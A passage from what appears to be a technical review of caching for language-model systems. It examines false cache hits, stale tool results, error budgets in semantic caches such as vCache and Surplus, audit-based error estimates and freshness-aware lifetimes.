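Four other formulas caused another 65 errors, all on hits. These errors came from differences in whether tax rates were given as percentages or decimals, whether amounts were in millions or in full, and how numbers were rounded. Together, the five formulas produced 127 of the 135 wrong hits, although CacheSpec stored about two dozen programs in other runs on this data. Some of these errors, such as rounding differences, would hardly matter to a reader, but others would make a figure wrong by a factor of a million.

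A hit can also fail because the small model gives a correct stored program the wrong inputs. In a shopping test, the share of hits that were wrong fell from 2.78% to 0.17% when a model with 4 billion parameters replaced one with 0.6 billion. An input error, such as a misread price, does not carry over to the next request.

### A cache that was almost always wrong

*CacheSpec* also reports results for GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache that returns whole responses. On 10,136 shopping requests, GPTCache had a hit rate of 91.8% and an accuracy of 8.1%. Without a cache, the same model had an accuracy of 92.7%. Only about two of GPTCache's 9,300 hits were correct, so nearly all its correct answers came from misses.

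The stored responses may have been almost all correct. For example, if one shopper wants an extra-large, machine-washable "lazy tuxedo" t-shirt for under $261, the right response is a search with those keywords and that price limit. But whole prompts requesting other products are similar enough to match, so GPTCache can send another shopper the search for the t-shirt. Only about 830 misses could have created entries, so each entry answered at least 11 later requests on average, nearly always wrongly.

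On the finance questions, however, GPTCache had a hit rate of 63% and an accuracy of 94.6%, about the same as writing a new program each time. The researchers built the dataset by rewording a small set of questions while keeping the answers the same, so similar questions usually had the same answer, which probably explains the result. This makes the data an easy test for any cache, including CacheSpec.

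### How unevenly queries use the entries

The harm from a bad entry depends on how many queries use it. In *KGCache*, Stanic, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They studied systems that answer questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and other entities. Each cache entry holds everything linked directly to one entity. These entries are source facts rather than subanswers, but subanswers should be reused in a similar pattern because a subquestion usually asks about one named entity.

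No question in the two datasets repeated another word for word, but 62% of entity lookups in one and 67% in the other involved an entity that came up more than once. This supports the basic case for storing subanswers, since parts of questions recur much more often than whole questions do.

Some entities were looked up more often than others, but no small group dominated. In the WebQSP dataset, the 10 most popular entities accounted for 5.4% of lookups, the top 50 for 17.7% and the top 100 for 28.6%. An error in a top-10 entry would affect about 5 lookups per 1,000 on average, and an error in an entry ranked 51 to 100 would affect about 2.

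Some of these repeats occur within a single question, and the counts don't separate them from repeats across questions. On WebQSP, a cache that kept only the 10 most recently used entities had a hit rate of 16.6%, while one preloaded with the 10 most popular entities had a hit rate of 2.9%. Shuffling the questions changed both rates little. This suggests that many repeats come from looking up the same entity more than once for one question, in which case the errors from a bad entry would stay within that question. Real users' questions might also concentrate on a few topics much more than benchmark questions do.

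### Passing an answer to an unrelated problem

Liu and colleagues tested how carrying work from one problem into the next affects a model's success. They gave models 250 pairs of mathematics problems and varied what the prompt for the second problem included from the first. Across four DeepSeek models, average success on the second problem was 36.2% with nothing from the first, 57.2% with its answer, and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning. Including the earlier answer appears to raise success by 21 percentage points.

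But the problems in each pair were unrelated. In one pair, the answer to the first problem doesn't help solve the second. The first problem is to count the two-digit squares that end in 6, and the answer is 2. The second is to find the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶, which is 13,535.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. The version with the first answer told the model that the second question was a different problem and that it should "think step by step", while the version with nothing from the first problem left this out. That instruction may explain much of the gain, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the answer.

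The same design makes the results nearly useless for studying inherited errors, because a wrong answer to the first problem can't mislead a model about the second the way a wrong headquarters sends a search to the wrong city. Liu and colleagues also compared choosing which first answers to pass on by majority vote with choosing them by checking against the answer key. Success on the second problem differed by at most 1.6 points for any model. A small difference is unsurprising if the first answer doesn't matter, so it doesn't show that voting is as good as checking in tasks where the first answer does matter. The score also counted a pair as a success if any continuation solved the second problem, even if the first answer was wrong.

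Intermediate answers matter much more when the steps depend on each other. In an experiment on multi-step problems in *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), models did better on the final question when given one intermediate subquestion with its correct answer. The subquestion alone helped little. This experiment measures the benefit of a correct subanswer, and the harm from a wrong one may be larger or smaller.

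### What one planted mistake does

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the harm directly, within single queries. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, they had a model introduce a mistake into one step of its earlier reasoning, redo the later steps and answer again. The final answer changed 33.6% of the time when the model had answered each subquestion separately, as Ought proposed, but only 9.6% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

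Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted final answers to depend on the written steps so that people could check the reasoning by reading it. That dependence also makes a wrong subanswer more likely to corrupt the final answer. Their 33.6% figure includes all changed answers, even any that changed from wrong to right. It may also underestimate the effect on open-ended questions, because half the test questions had only two options, and a wrong fact can easily leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

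Gurram found a larger effect in AI agents that look things up with simulated tools. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the test program changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent then received a true answer to a different question, much as it would from a false hit. Across seven models, 286 (55%) of the 516 answers that were correct without this change became wrong with it. Where the altered call ran and no other call failed, 67% became wrong. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly.

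Gurram's results also show that a poor grading method can miss this damage. Across all 1,085 pairs of runs, the planted error raised the share of wrong answers by 22 percentage points. Grading by a panel of three language models showed a rise of only 2.5 points. The panel had only descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", with no correct answers to compare against, so it couldn't check whether a temperature was right.

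These two experiments suggest, very roughly, that a wrong subanswer spoils a third to two-thirds of the final answers that use it. Both used models far behind today's best, which may be better at detecting contradictions. Gurram's tasks are also at the upper end, because the looked-up value was often most of the final answer.

Later steps don't expose the mistake because they build on the wrong subanswer. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that had to follow a chain from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and finally to Rio Linda. It wrongly accepted Francis J. Banfield as the person, found evidence that fitted his name but not the original question, moved on to New York City and answered New Jersey.

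The format of a cache entry may make models more likely to use it even when it is wrong. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested how readily models use a new value placed beside older stored text. They used it over 90% of the time when it was written with the question it answered, and only about 10% of the time when it wasn't. When the question was included, models used false values almost as often as true ones. DeFT-RAG pairs every answer with a subquestion that names everything it asks about, so its wrong entries probably have a similarly persuasive form.

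### Planting the mistake in a shared cache

None of these experiments puts a wrong subanswer into a shared cache and counts how many decomposed queries fail as a result. The closest model for such an experiment is *Sherlock* (2025), which plants a fault at one step of a workflow, reruns everything after that step and measures the change in final accuracy. Averaging the change over many faults gives a score for how vulnerable the workflow is at that step. The same method could work for a cache entry, with every later query rerun instead of every later step.

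The experiment could use MuSiQue and a system like DeFT-RAG. A first run would fill the cache and log which entries each final answer used. The researchers would then pick correct entries with different reaches and change one at a time to a plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. After each change, they would rerun every query that had used the changed entry or any entry built on it, because those dependent entries could change too. Each rerun would start with all other entries unchanged.

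The researchers would also need to repeat the run without a planted error. In Kang and Li's comparison, about 5% of the answers that were right without reuse became wrong with it, and some of that may have been ordinary variation between runs. Suppose an entry has a reach of 40 and all 40 answers are correct at first. If ordinary variation makes 5% of them wrong on a rerun, that is about 2 answers. If the planted error makes a third of them wrong, that is about 13, which is easy to distinguish from 2. For entries with a reach of two, the researchers would have to combine results from many entries.

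A further version would plant the same mistake in only one query and have the others recompute the subanswer. The difference in the number of errors between this version and the shared one would measure the damage due to sharing. Running the queries in several orders would also show how much the results depend on which query stores its answer first.

Grading should use known correct answers and count confident wrong answers separately from refusals, since a user can see that a refused question has failed. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs can contain the same planted error and end in the same wrong answer even though only one encountered evidence against the error. A test should therefore record whether contradicting evidence appeared and, if so, whether it appeared before the error affected the result. If no such evidence appears, better reasoning at the final step won't help much, and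 the error has to be caught in the cache.

The results should then list each planted entry's reach and the number of answers it made wrong, because an average over all entries would hide any clustering.

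## Replayed query streams: wrong matches and error budgets

False hits are easier to count than wrong entries because a researcher can run a log of queries through a cache and check each match, without planting mistakes. Several groups have done this with semantic caches, and some have built caches designed to keep wrong answers within an error budget, which they mostly do. But in these tests "wrong" usually means that the stored answer belongs to a different question or differs from the model's fresh answer, and an answer can do either without being false.

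### Why a single threshold fails

A semantic cache accepts a match when the cosine between the two queries' embeddings reaches a threshold. *ContextCache* (2025) writes the cosine as

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

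"Explain Round Robin scheduling" and "Explain Shortest Job First scheduling" have a cosine above 0.92, according to Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, in *Verified Semantic Prompt Caching*. They are questions about two different ways for a computer to share its processor among tasks. Round Robin gives each task a short turn, while Shortest Job First runs the quickest task to completion. An explanation of one is a wrong answer to the other. For comparison, Schroeder and colleagues give a cosine above 0.75 for "Where was Roger Federer born" and "In which town did Roger Federer grow up". A threshold low enough to match the Federer questions would also match the scheduling ones. (Even the Federer match is only safe if he grew up where he was born.)

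*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested more pairs like the scheduling one, using questions about business data. Of 200 test queries, 146 differed from a stored query in a detail such as the region, the time period or a "not". All 146 were similar enough to pass the embedding threshold, so a cache with no further check would have answered them all wrongly. The researchers wrote these queries to be confusing, so the result doesn't show how often such pairs come up in practice. With extra checks, the cache rejected all 146 and still served 47 of the 54 true paraphrases.

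A threshold that suits one set of queries can also be useless for another. When Cui ran GPTCache on several streams with a threshold of 0.97, it answered 66% of queries from the cache on a stream of chat prompts but only 0.3% on a mixture of datasets. In the worst run, about 5% of all queries got a wrong cached answer. The same problem was more extreme in the CacheSpec tests, where GPTCache collapsed on the shopping requests. A researcher at a car-sharing company told Schroeder and colleagues that the company could not deploy a semantic cache because false hits were "too high and unpredictable".

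### How a replay works

In a replay, each cache starts empty and receives the logged queries one at a time. For each query, it finds the nearest stored query and either returns the stored answer or calls the model. Labels already show which queries can share an answer, so the test program can score each hit immediately. The program can then run the same queries through another cache, or through the same cache in a different order.

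Cui used three streams from a benchmark that Schroeder and colleagues had built for their cache, vCache. They contain 51,037 chat prompts, 36,000 classification prompts and 120,000 web searches. Cui shuffled each stream into five orders. Two further streams kept the benchmark's own order. One of these has the classification prompts sorted by class, which tests how well a cache handles changes in the kind of query over time.

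The error budget δ is a share of all queries, including those the cache doesn't answer. Let *h*ₜ be 1 if query *t* is a hit and 0 if it is a miss, and let *c*ₜ be 1 if the nearest stored answer is correct for that query. Over *T* queries, the cache must satisfy

(1/*T*) Σ *h*ₜ(1−*c*ₜ) ≤ δ.

At a budget of 1%, then, a cache may give at most 1,200 wrong answers to the 120,000 web searches.

### vCache's separate rule for each entry

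vCache learns how similar a new query must be for each stored answer separately. Whenever it calls the model, it compares the fresh answer with the nearest stored one and records whether the stored answer would have been correct. From these labels it fits a curve for each entry,

P(correct at similarity *s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*s*−θ))),

where θ is the similarity at which the stored answer has an even chance of being correct and γ controls how steeply that chance rises. A few labels can't fix the curve precisely, so vCache uses a pessimistic estimate, α, of the probability that the stored answer is correct.

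It then decides at random. It serves the stored answer with probability δ/(1−α), or always if that exceeds 1, and otherwise calls the model, which yields another label. If the true chance of being correct is at least α, the chance that the query gets a wrong cached answer is at most

[δ/(1−α)] × (1−α) = δ.

Suppose the error budget is 1% and α is 95%, so the stored answer has a 5% risk of being wrong. vCache serves it a fifth of the time, which brings the overall risk down to 1%. It always serves the stored answer if α is 99% or more, but does so only 2% of the time if α is 50%.

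This is safe, but in the 95% case it sends four out of five queries to the model even though the stored answer would nearly always have been right. vCache also serves nothing from an entry with fewer than four labels of its own, and Cui found that such entries were involved in 33–64% of its decisions on the shuffled streams. Across the three shuffled streams and budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, vCache made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed. A program that chose the best threshold for each entry with hindsight could have served at least four times as many hits within the 1% budget.

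*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but trains a better measure of similarity, and its errors also stay below the budget. But the gain in hits can be small. In Cui's test on web searches with a 1% error budget, the hit rate rose from 3.01% to 3.17%.

The guarantee depends on the curve having the right shape and on the queries being independent draws from an unchanging mix. vCache exceeded its 2% error budget on the sorted classification stream, by 43% in the worst run.

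A single threshold for the whole cache can fail far worse when the mix of queries changes. Cui tested a method that sends the first 10% of a stream to the model, uses the labels to choose a threshold and then keeps it. On the sorted stream with a 1% budget, the error rate ended at 11.4 to 12.5 times the budget, which is over 5,000 wrong answers where the budget allowed 450. The threshold was safe for the classes at the start of the stream, but the later classes needed a stricter one.

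### How Surplus shares the budget

Cui's own cache, Surplus, treats the error budget as a total for the whole stream, so some queries can carry more than the average risk when others carry less.

A made-up example shows the advantage of pooling the error budget. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive and the budget is 1%, or 10 wrong answers. The nearest stored answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong for 400 queries, a 2% chance for 300, and a 10% chance for 200. The other 100 have no useful match. If vCache had these exact probabilities, it would serve all of the first group, half of the second and a tenth of the third, for 570 hits with 7 expected errors. A cache that pools the budget can serve all of the first two groups, for 700 hits with 8 expected errors.

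To do this, Surplus must rank queries by risk even when an entry has few labels. It groups paraphrases into clusters. When the model confirms that a stored answer also suits a somewhat different wording, Surplus adds that wording to the same cluster. It fits one curve of the kind vCache uses to the entry's labels and another to the cluster's labels, then uses whichever gives the lower risk. If neither has enough labels, it uses the record of other clusters with a similar number of correct labels.

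Surplus then sorts queries into 48 bins from lowest to highest risk. After every 100 decisions, it estimates how many errors it would make by serving the safest bin, then the safest two, and so on. It opens as many bins as fit within about three quarters of the budget, after allowing for uncertainty. Queries in open bins mostly get stored answers, and those in closed bins go to the model. Each call to the model also shows whether the stored answer would have been correct, so Surplus can reopen a bin that has become safer without extra calls to check it.

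This is how Surplus can answer "best workout plan for weight loss" with the stored answer to "best workout routine to lose weight". vCache sent the first query to the model, even though the stored entry had 12 labels.

### Estimating unseen errors from audits

When a cache serves a stored answer, it has no fresh answer to compare it with. Surplus therefore audits a random 20% of the queries in open bins by calling the model anyway and checking whether the stored answer would have been correct. Audited queries get the fresh answer, so users never receive the wrong answers that the audits find. But these errors can help estimate how many wrong answers users received on unaudited queries.

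Let φ be the probability of an audit. For the *i*-th query in an open bin, let *X*ᵢ be 1 if the stored answer is wrong, and let *U*ᵢ be 1 if Surplus audits the query. The number of wrong answers found is *A* = Σ*U*ᵢ*X*ᵢ, and the number served is *S* = Σ(1−*U*ᵢ)*X*ᵢ. The estimate of *S* is

[(1−φ)/φ] × *A*.

To see why this works, take one query and treat *X*ᵢ as fixed. On average, the query adds φ*X*ᵢ to the errors found, so it adds

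[(1−φ)/φ] × φ*X*ᵢ = (1−φ)*X*ᵢ

to the estimate. It also adds (1−φ)*X*ᵢ, on average, to the errors served. The expected difference is zero for every query and therefore for any number of queries added together.

The argument assumes only that the decision to audit is independent of whether the stored answer is wrong and of everything that happened before it. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, whatever order the queries arrive in, and even if the error rate changes or the cache opens or closes bins in response to earlier audits.

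When φ is 20%, Surplus estimates that users received four wrong answers for each one it finds. Suppose 10,000 queries fall in open bins and the stored answer is wrong for 50 of them. Surplus audits about 2,000 queries and finds about 10 of the errors. If it finds exactly 10, it correctly estimates that it served 40 wrong answers. If it finds 7, it estimates 28 but served 43, and if it finds 13, it estimates 52 but served 37. In this example, the gap between the estimate and the true number has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8/0.2), or about 14. The estimate is therefore useful over a long stream but unreliable when there have been few errors.

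Surplus keeps an error ledger that compares the errors made so far with the budget earned so far. It tracks two running totals, the audit estimate and the sum of the estimated risks of all the answers it has served, and uses the larger. If that total exceeds the budget, Surplus closes bins. On the two streams in the benchmark's own order, errors stayed within the budget when Cui removed either the ledger or the free labels, but removing both raised them to as much as 1.23 times the budget.

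The full Surplus system stayed within budget in every run of all 15 combinations of stream and budget, and its worst run used 84% of the budget. vCache did so in 14 combinations, and the threshold chosen from the start of the stream did so in 12. Surplus also served 40% more hits than vCache on the shuffled streams, but on the sorted stream with a 1% budget, vCache served slightly more and still kept to the budget. These results are strong evidence that Surplus stays within budget, but they don't guarantee it, because Cui proved that the audit estimate is unbiased, not that the errors will always stay below δ.

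### What a 1% budget allows

Because the budget counts all queries, a cache that rarely scores a hit can keep to it while many of its hits are wrong. Dividing Cui's error rates by the hit rates gives these averages for the shuffled streams at a budget of 1%:

| Stream | Cache | Share of queries served from the cache | Wrong cached answers, as a share of all queries | Wrong cached answers, as a share of hits |
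|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | vCache | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Chat prompts | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
| Classification | vCache | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| Classification | Surplus | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | vCache | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% |
| Web searches | Surplus | 6.9% | 0.66% | 9.6% |

On web searches, about one cached answer in ten was wrong, even though both caches stayed well within the error budget. An operator may be satisfied with an overall error rate of 0.66%, but a user who gets a cached answer has a 9.6% chance that it is wrong.

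The replays treat each query as a whole, but a decomposed query may use several cached subanswers. If each lookup has a 1% chance of returning a wrong subanswer, up to 4% of queries with four lookups will contain at least one error. To keep that figure to 1%, the error budget for each lookup would have to be 0.25%. This calculation is cautious because not every wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong.

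The budget also sets no separate limit for each entry, so all 1,200 errors allowed on the web-search stream could come from one bad entry. vCache's rule is stricter than Surplus's in this respect because it limits errors on each query. If 2,000 queries have the same entry as their nearest match, vCache allows that entry about 20 wrong answers on average, provided its assumptions hold. Surplus accepts the lower of the entry's risk and the cluster's, so a bad entry could keep looking safe because its neighbours are good.

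Audits tend to find popular bad entries. With a 20% audit rate, Surplus serves an average of four wrong answers from an entry before the first audit that could expose it. If an entry is wrong for 20 queries in open bins, there is about a 1% chance that none of those queries is audited. But the audit only adds a label, and Surplus doesn't withdraw the entry or correct the answers already served.

The budget also doesn't cover errors that pass from one entry to another. If a wrong hit returned Bardstown in the headquarters example, the next entry would hold Bardstown's true population. An audit of that entry would find no error, but the query would still fail because it needed the population of New Orleans.

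### When agreement hides a mistake

Cui's main results don't test whether the stored answers are true. For the chat prompts and web searches, a hit counts as correct if the benchmark puts the new query and the stored one in the same group of equivalent queries. The web-search data doesn't contain answers. For the classification prompts, the test compares answer strings generated by a language model, Llama 3. These labels can reveal an answer that went to the wrong question, but if the answer was wrong to begin with, every paraphrase that receives it counts as a success. *TweakLLM* (2025) used people's judgments of whether two questions were duplicates, which may be more reliable labels but also don't test whether the answer is true.

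In live use, vCache gets its labels by comparing the stored answer with a fresh one from the model. A wrong cached answer then either disagrees with the fresh answer, in which case it counts against the budget, or agrees with a fresh answer that is also wrong. This gives

error rate with the cache ≤ error rate without it + δ.

If reuse stays within a 1% error budget, it has raised the average error rate by at most one percentage point, but more than 1% of the cached answers may still be false.

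*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Zhou and colleagues tested their own version of vCache on questions that take two to four steps through a database of facts, and changed some of the facts during the test. Without a cache, the five small language models they used answered only 8–38% of the questions correctly. With vCache's error budget set at 2%, accuracy was almost unchanged, and the best model scored 37.7%, against 37.9% without the cache. Yet 62–92% of the cache hits were wrong when judged against the true answers. The cache was repeating the models' own mistakes about as often as the models made them.

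When the cache received labels based on the true answers instead, it served only 3% of queries. The same rule that had accepted many wrong answers now rejected nearly everything, because few cached answers were worth reusing.

This version of vCache used a smaller embedding model than the original, and Zhou and colleagues note that they would need the original code to confirm one part of the calculation. The exact hit rates may therefore not carry over. Stronger models would also repeat far fewer mistakes, but comparing stored answers with fresh ones would still miss those mistakes.

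The mistakes most likely to go undetected are the ones a model makes consistently. Occasional mistakes are much easier to catch. If a cache had stored one of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from Liu's low-temperature test and checked it with a second call to the model, the new answer would have matched the stored one about 98% of the time. Consistent mistakes largely undo the advantage of auditing popular entries, since a hundred audits by the same model may all repeat the original error. Audits may also miss a stale entry if the model's knowledge is equally out of date.

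Checking for agreement can also mislead when the stored answer is right and the fresh one is wrong, because the cache records an error against the correct entry. Zhou and colleagues' version of vCache adds a new entry only when it marks the stored answer as wrong, so it would then store the wrong fresh answer alongside the correct one.

Cui flipped 5% or 10% of the labels to test whether Surplus could handle unreliable ones. Surplus stayed within its error budget but produced fewer hits. Random flips are a mild test, though, because they scatter across entries, whereas a model that always makes the same mistake on an entry can falsely approve it at every check.

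Changing the judge made a bigger difference. When Qwen3-8B, a small language model, decided which chat answers could be reused, Surplus's hit rate at a 1% budget fell from about 25% to 8.5%. With the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the hit rate was 4.8%. Much of the benefit of reuse therefore depends on how strictly a correct answer is defined. Errors stayed within the budget each time because the cache learned from the same judge that later graded it.

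Cui also had two members of the research group review samples of the hits. They agreed almost perfectly on the 49 web searches that both labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.957, where 1 is complete agreement). In a blind comparison on chat prompts, Surplus gave 6.7 more correct answers from the cache per 100 queries than vCache did. But the reviewers were stricter about web searches than the benchmark labels, so the true error rate there is probably above the 0.66% in the table. Other tests that rely on the same benchmark's labels share this problem. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache in which a language model approves matches in the background, but its replay uses the benchmark labels in place of that model. The results therefore show how the cache would perform if the model always agreed with those labels.

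Another problem is that these replays use queries from ordinary users, while an attacker would choose queries that the cache is likely to match wrongly. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which deliberate collisions of this kind carried over from one embedding model to another.

Researchers can score a replay against true answers. In *MemBoost*, Köster, Liu and colleagues (2026) made streams of 5,000 requests by repeatedly drawing from 768 multiple-choice business questions, some much more often than others. A small model either answered from stored results or passed the question to a larger model. In the most uneven stream, the system with the smallest model scored 87.4%, while the larger model alone scored 85.0%. They attribute the difference to the reuse of correct answers, which avoids new mistakes. That explanation seems doubtful because they set the larger model's temperature to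 0, so it should nearly always give the same answer to a repeated question.

A few popular questions may explain the result better. In the distribution used, the most popular question accounts for about a third of requests and the seventh most popular for about 2.2%, so a different stored answer to one question near seventh place could produce almost all of the 2.4-point gain. If the stored answer to the top question were wrong, about 1,700 of the 5,000 requests would fail, and every audit that relied on the same model's answer could still pass.

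## Tool results that were right when stored

Stale entries are a particular problem in caches of tool calls, the requests an AI agent sends to outside programs to search the web, read a database or look up a price.

### Why agents cache tool calls

Tool calls are slow and often cost money. Ruan, Bi and colleagues (2025) report in *Cortex* that a Google search costs half a cent and takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, and that outside lookups took 40–50% of a small search agent's running time. Google limits how many searches a user can make per minute, so busy agents must wait and retry. In one test, the Cortex cache cut outside calls from about 1,300 to 103 and the share of retries from 25% to 0.5%.

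Two identical tool calls can have different correct answers. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. Both read commands are identical, so a cache that compares only the tool's name and inputs would return the old version of the file. Similarly, agents working on different videos may all request captions for segments 1 and 2, but the correct captions depend on the video.

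TVCACHE therefore gives an agent a stored result only if the agent has made the same earlier calls in the same order. It is meant for training, where many copies of an agent attempt the same task, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). When comparing histories, TVCACHE skips calls that a developer has marked as harmless and treats all others as changing the sandbox. Average hit rates ranged from 14% to 64% across the tests, and training rewards stayed about the same.

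This works because only the agent's own calls can change the sandbox. Prices, weather and company headquarters change without any call from the agent, so its history can't show that a stored answer is out of date.

### Reads, writes and ToolCaching's rules

Reusing the stored result of a call that only reads data risks a stale answer, but doing this for a call that changes something is worse, because the change never happens. If a cache returned a stored "message sent" for a new request to send a message, the agent would continue as though the message had gone out. A write can also make stored reads stale, as when a payment changes an account balance that was stored earlier.

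ToolCaching, which Zhai and colleagues published in January 2026, uses a language model to label each call as a lookup or a command and to suggest a lifetime. The default lifetimes are zero for commands, 60 seconds for real-time data, five minutes for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. Fixed rules then reject all commands and anything with a lifetime of 60 seconds or less, so with the defaults ToolCaching never stores real-time data. It prioritises the remaining calls that are slow and expensive and have small results and long lifetimes.

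Zhai and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own hand labels on 50 calls. The model got the type right for 49 and the lifetime for 46. The published scores don't show whether the one wrong type was a command labelled as a lookup, which could leave a message unsent, or a lookup labelled as a command, which would only miss a chance to reuse a stored result. For payments and messages, it seems safer to have a developer mark the commands, since there are usually few of them. The lifetime test is weaker evidence because it compares the model's estimates with a person's, not with how long the facts stayed true.

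The other experiments measured hit rates, delays and costs. On 500 film-recommendation questions, a large enough cache served 51% of calls and cut the delay from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. Zhai and colleagues did not count how many of the reused results were stale.

In Ruan and colleagues' accuracy tests, Cortex scored about the same as an agent without a cache. But the tests used benchmarks such as MuSiQue, whose answer keys never change, so they could not reveal stale entries. Cortex has a small model score each answer's stability from 1 (today's weather in Paris) to 10 (who painted the *Mona Lisa*), which affects how long the answer is stored. It also sends five recent queries a minute to the live source, compares the results with the stored ones and adjusts how strictly it matches queries. This check could detect a stale entry, but stricter matching won't remove it, as with the Matterhorn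 entry.

### What a fixed lifetime costs

The simplest protection is to delete each entry after a fixed time *T*. Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate λ. The probability that it has changed by the time the entry reaches age *a* is 1 − e^(−λ*a*). If hits fall evenly over the lifetime, the stale share is the average of this probability from age 0 to *T*:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λ*a*)) d*a* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*).

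If a fact changes once every 30 days on average and its stored entry has a lifetime of seven days, λ*T* is 7/30 and the stale share is about 11%. When λ*T* is small, the stale share is roughly λ*T*/2, so halving the lifetime halves the stale share and doubles the number of fetches. Reducing the share to 1% would require a lifetime of about 14 hours, which for a busy entry means about 50 fetches a month instead of four.

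The stale answers come in clusters. In 79% of weeks the fact doesn't change and every hit is correct. In the other 21%, about half the hits are wrong on average. If a decomposed query uses four such entries and the facts change independently, there is a 37% chance that at least one is stale.

Hits may also be spread unevenly over time. Ruan and colleagues point to surges in searches after major events, including the death of Elizabeth II and the accession of Charles III. A stored answer to "Who is the British monarch?" would have become wrong just as many more people were asking. In such cases the formula gives too low a figure.

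### FreshCache's limit on staleness risk

Different facts need different lifetimes. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, built FreshCache, which estimates the risk that a stored web result is stale and reuses it only if the risk is low enough. It sorts questions into classes and gives each a half-life *h*, the time after which half of the pages are expected to have changed. The estimated risk at age *a* is

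1 − 2^(−*ma*/*h*),

where *m* is 1.5 for a final answer, 1.2 for a list of search results and 1 for the text of a page. The highest acceptable risk is 10% for answers, 20% for lists and 35% for pages. If an answer is too old but the list is recent enough, FreshCache skips the search, gets the pages and writes a new answer.

For any one class, this rule amounts to a fixed lifetime. The table gives the longest time that FreshCache would reuse an answer, along with the stale shares that the lifetime formula predicts from the same half-lives:

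| Type of question | Half-life | Stale share with a one-day lifetime | Stale share with a seven-day lifetime | Longest reuse of an answer by FreshCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 1.6% | 10% | 2.2 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 2.1% | 14% | 1.6 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 40% | 87% | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 82% | 97% | 18 minutes |

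To test FreshCache, Mansoor and colleagues ran web searches for 8,072 questions and fetched the pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. Rewordings of the questions brought the total to 31,201 queries. They counted a hit as stale if the pages behind it had changed. At 24 hours, FreshCache avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of its hits were stale. A version that learned from further signals, such as how often each website changes, avoided 97% of searches, with 0.1% of hits stale. A semantic cache with a fixed lifetime for each class avoided 72%, and 14.9% of its hits were stale. No lifetime setting that Mansoor and colleagues tried made this cache better than the simpler FreshCache on both measures.

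A changed page often still supports the same answer. A small language model judged that only 34% of 396 page changes would have made a stored answer wrong. For historical facts and definitions, only 1 change in 22 would have done so, so the 22-day half-life mostly reflects page edits rather than changes in the facts. But the measure is too generous in two ways. It misses cases where the stored page stays the same but a newer page elsewhere gives a different answer. It also ignores false hits, even though FreshCache accepts a cosine similarity as low as 0.40 if the two questions pass a check for matching names. That check let through 5 of 20 mismatched pairs, including "Who did King Oedipus marry?" and "Which Beatle produced Life of Brian?"

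FreshCache did much worse on two outside benchmarks that tested whether reused answers had become wrong. On one, the learned version reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were stale. On the other, which covers daily news, it reused almost nothing. The simpler version reused answers for 25.1% of the news questions, with 16.3% stale, well above its 10% limit. FreshCache limits only the estimated risk, so the actual share of stale answers can exceed the limit when the estimates don't fit the questions.

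### Checking with the source

A fixed lifetime requires nothing from the source, but it keeps some outdated answers and discards many that are still correct. In the seven-day example, 79% of fetches after expiry would return the same answer as before.

Another method, revalidation, checks with the source that an old entry is still current before using it. On the web, a program can send a conditional request, and the server should reply "not modified" or send the new page. This takes a round trip even when nothing has changed, and it depends on how the server responds. When Mansoor and colleagues tried it on 53 pages whose servers appeared to support such requests, only 11.3% of the replies were "not modified", and the rest sent the whole page again. The average wait was 565 milliseconds, about half that of an ordinary fetch.

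Revalidation can also reject entries that are still good. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) studied agents that were about to act on data that had changed since they read it. A check for a new version number blocked 80% of the actions that the change had not made unsafe. A check of the specific conditions for the action, such as whether a file was still approved for release, blocked none of them, but it missed all five hazards that its list of conditions did not cover. A cache could similarly check whether the stored fact has changed, rather than whether the page has, but it would have to read the page again. If an agent uses a cached read to decide on a write, the database should check the conditions as part of the write, so that they cannot change between the check and the write.

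In the third method, the source notifies the cache whenever a fact changes, and the cache deletes the entry. This adds little overhead when changes are rare, and an entry is stale only until the notice arrives. However, the source needs a record of which caches hold the fact, which an operator can arrange for its own database but hardly for the open web. If a notice gets lost, the stale entry could stay in the cache indefinitely, so it still needs a limited lifetime.

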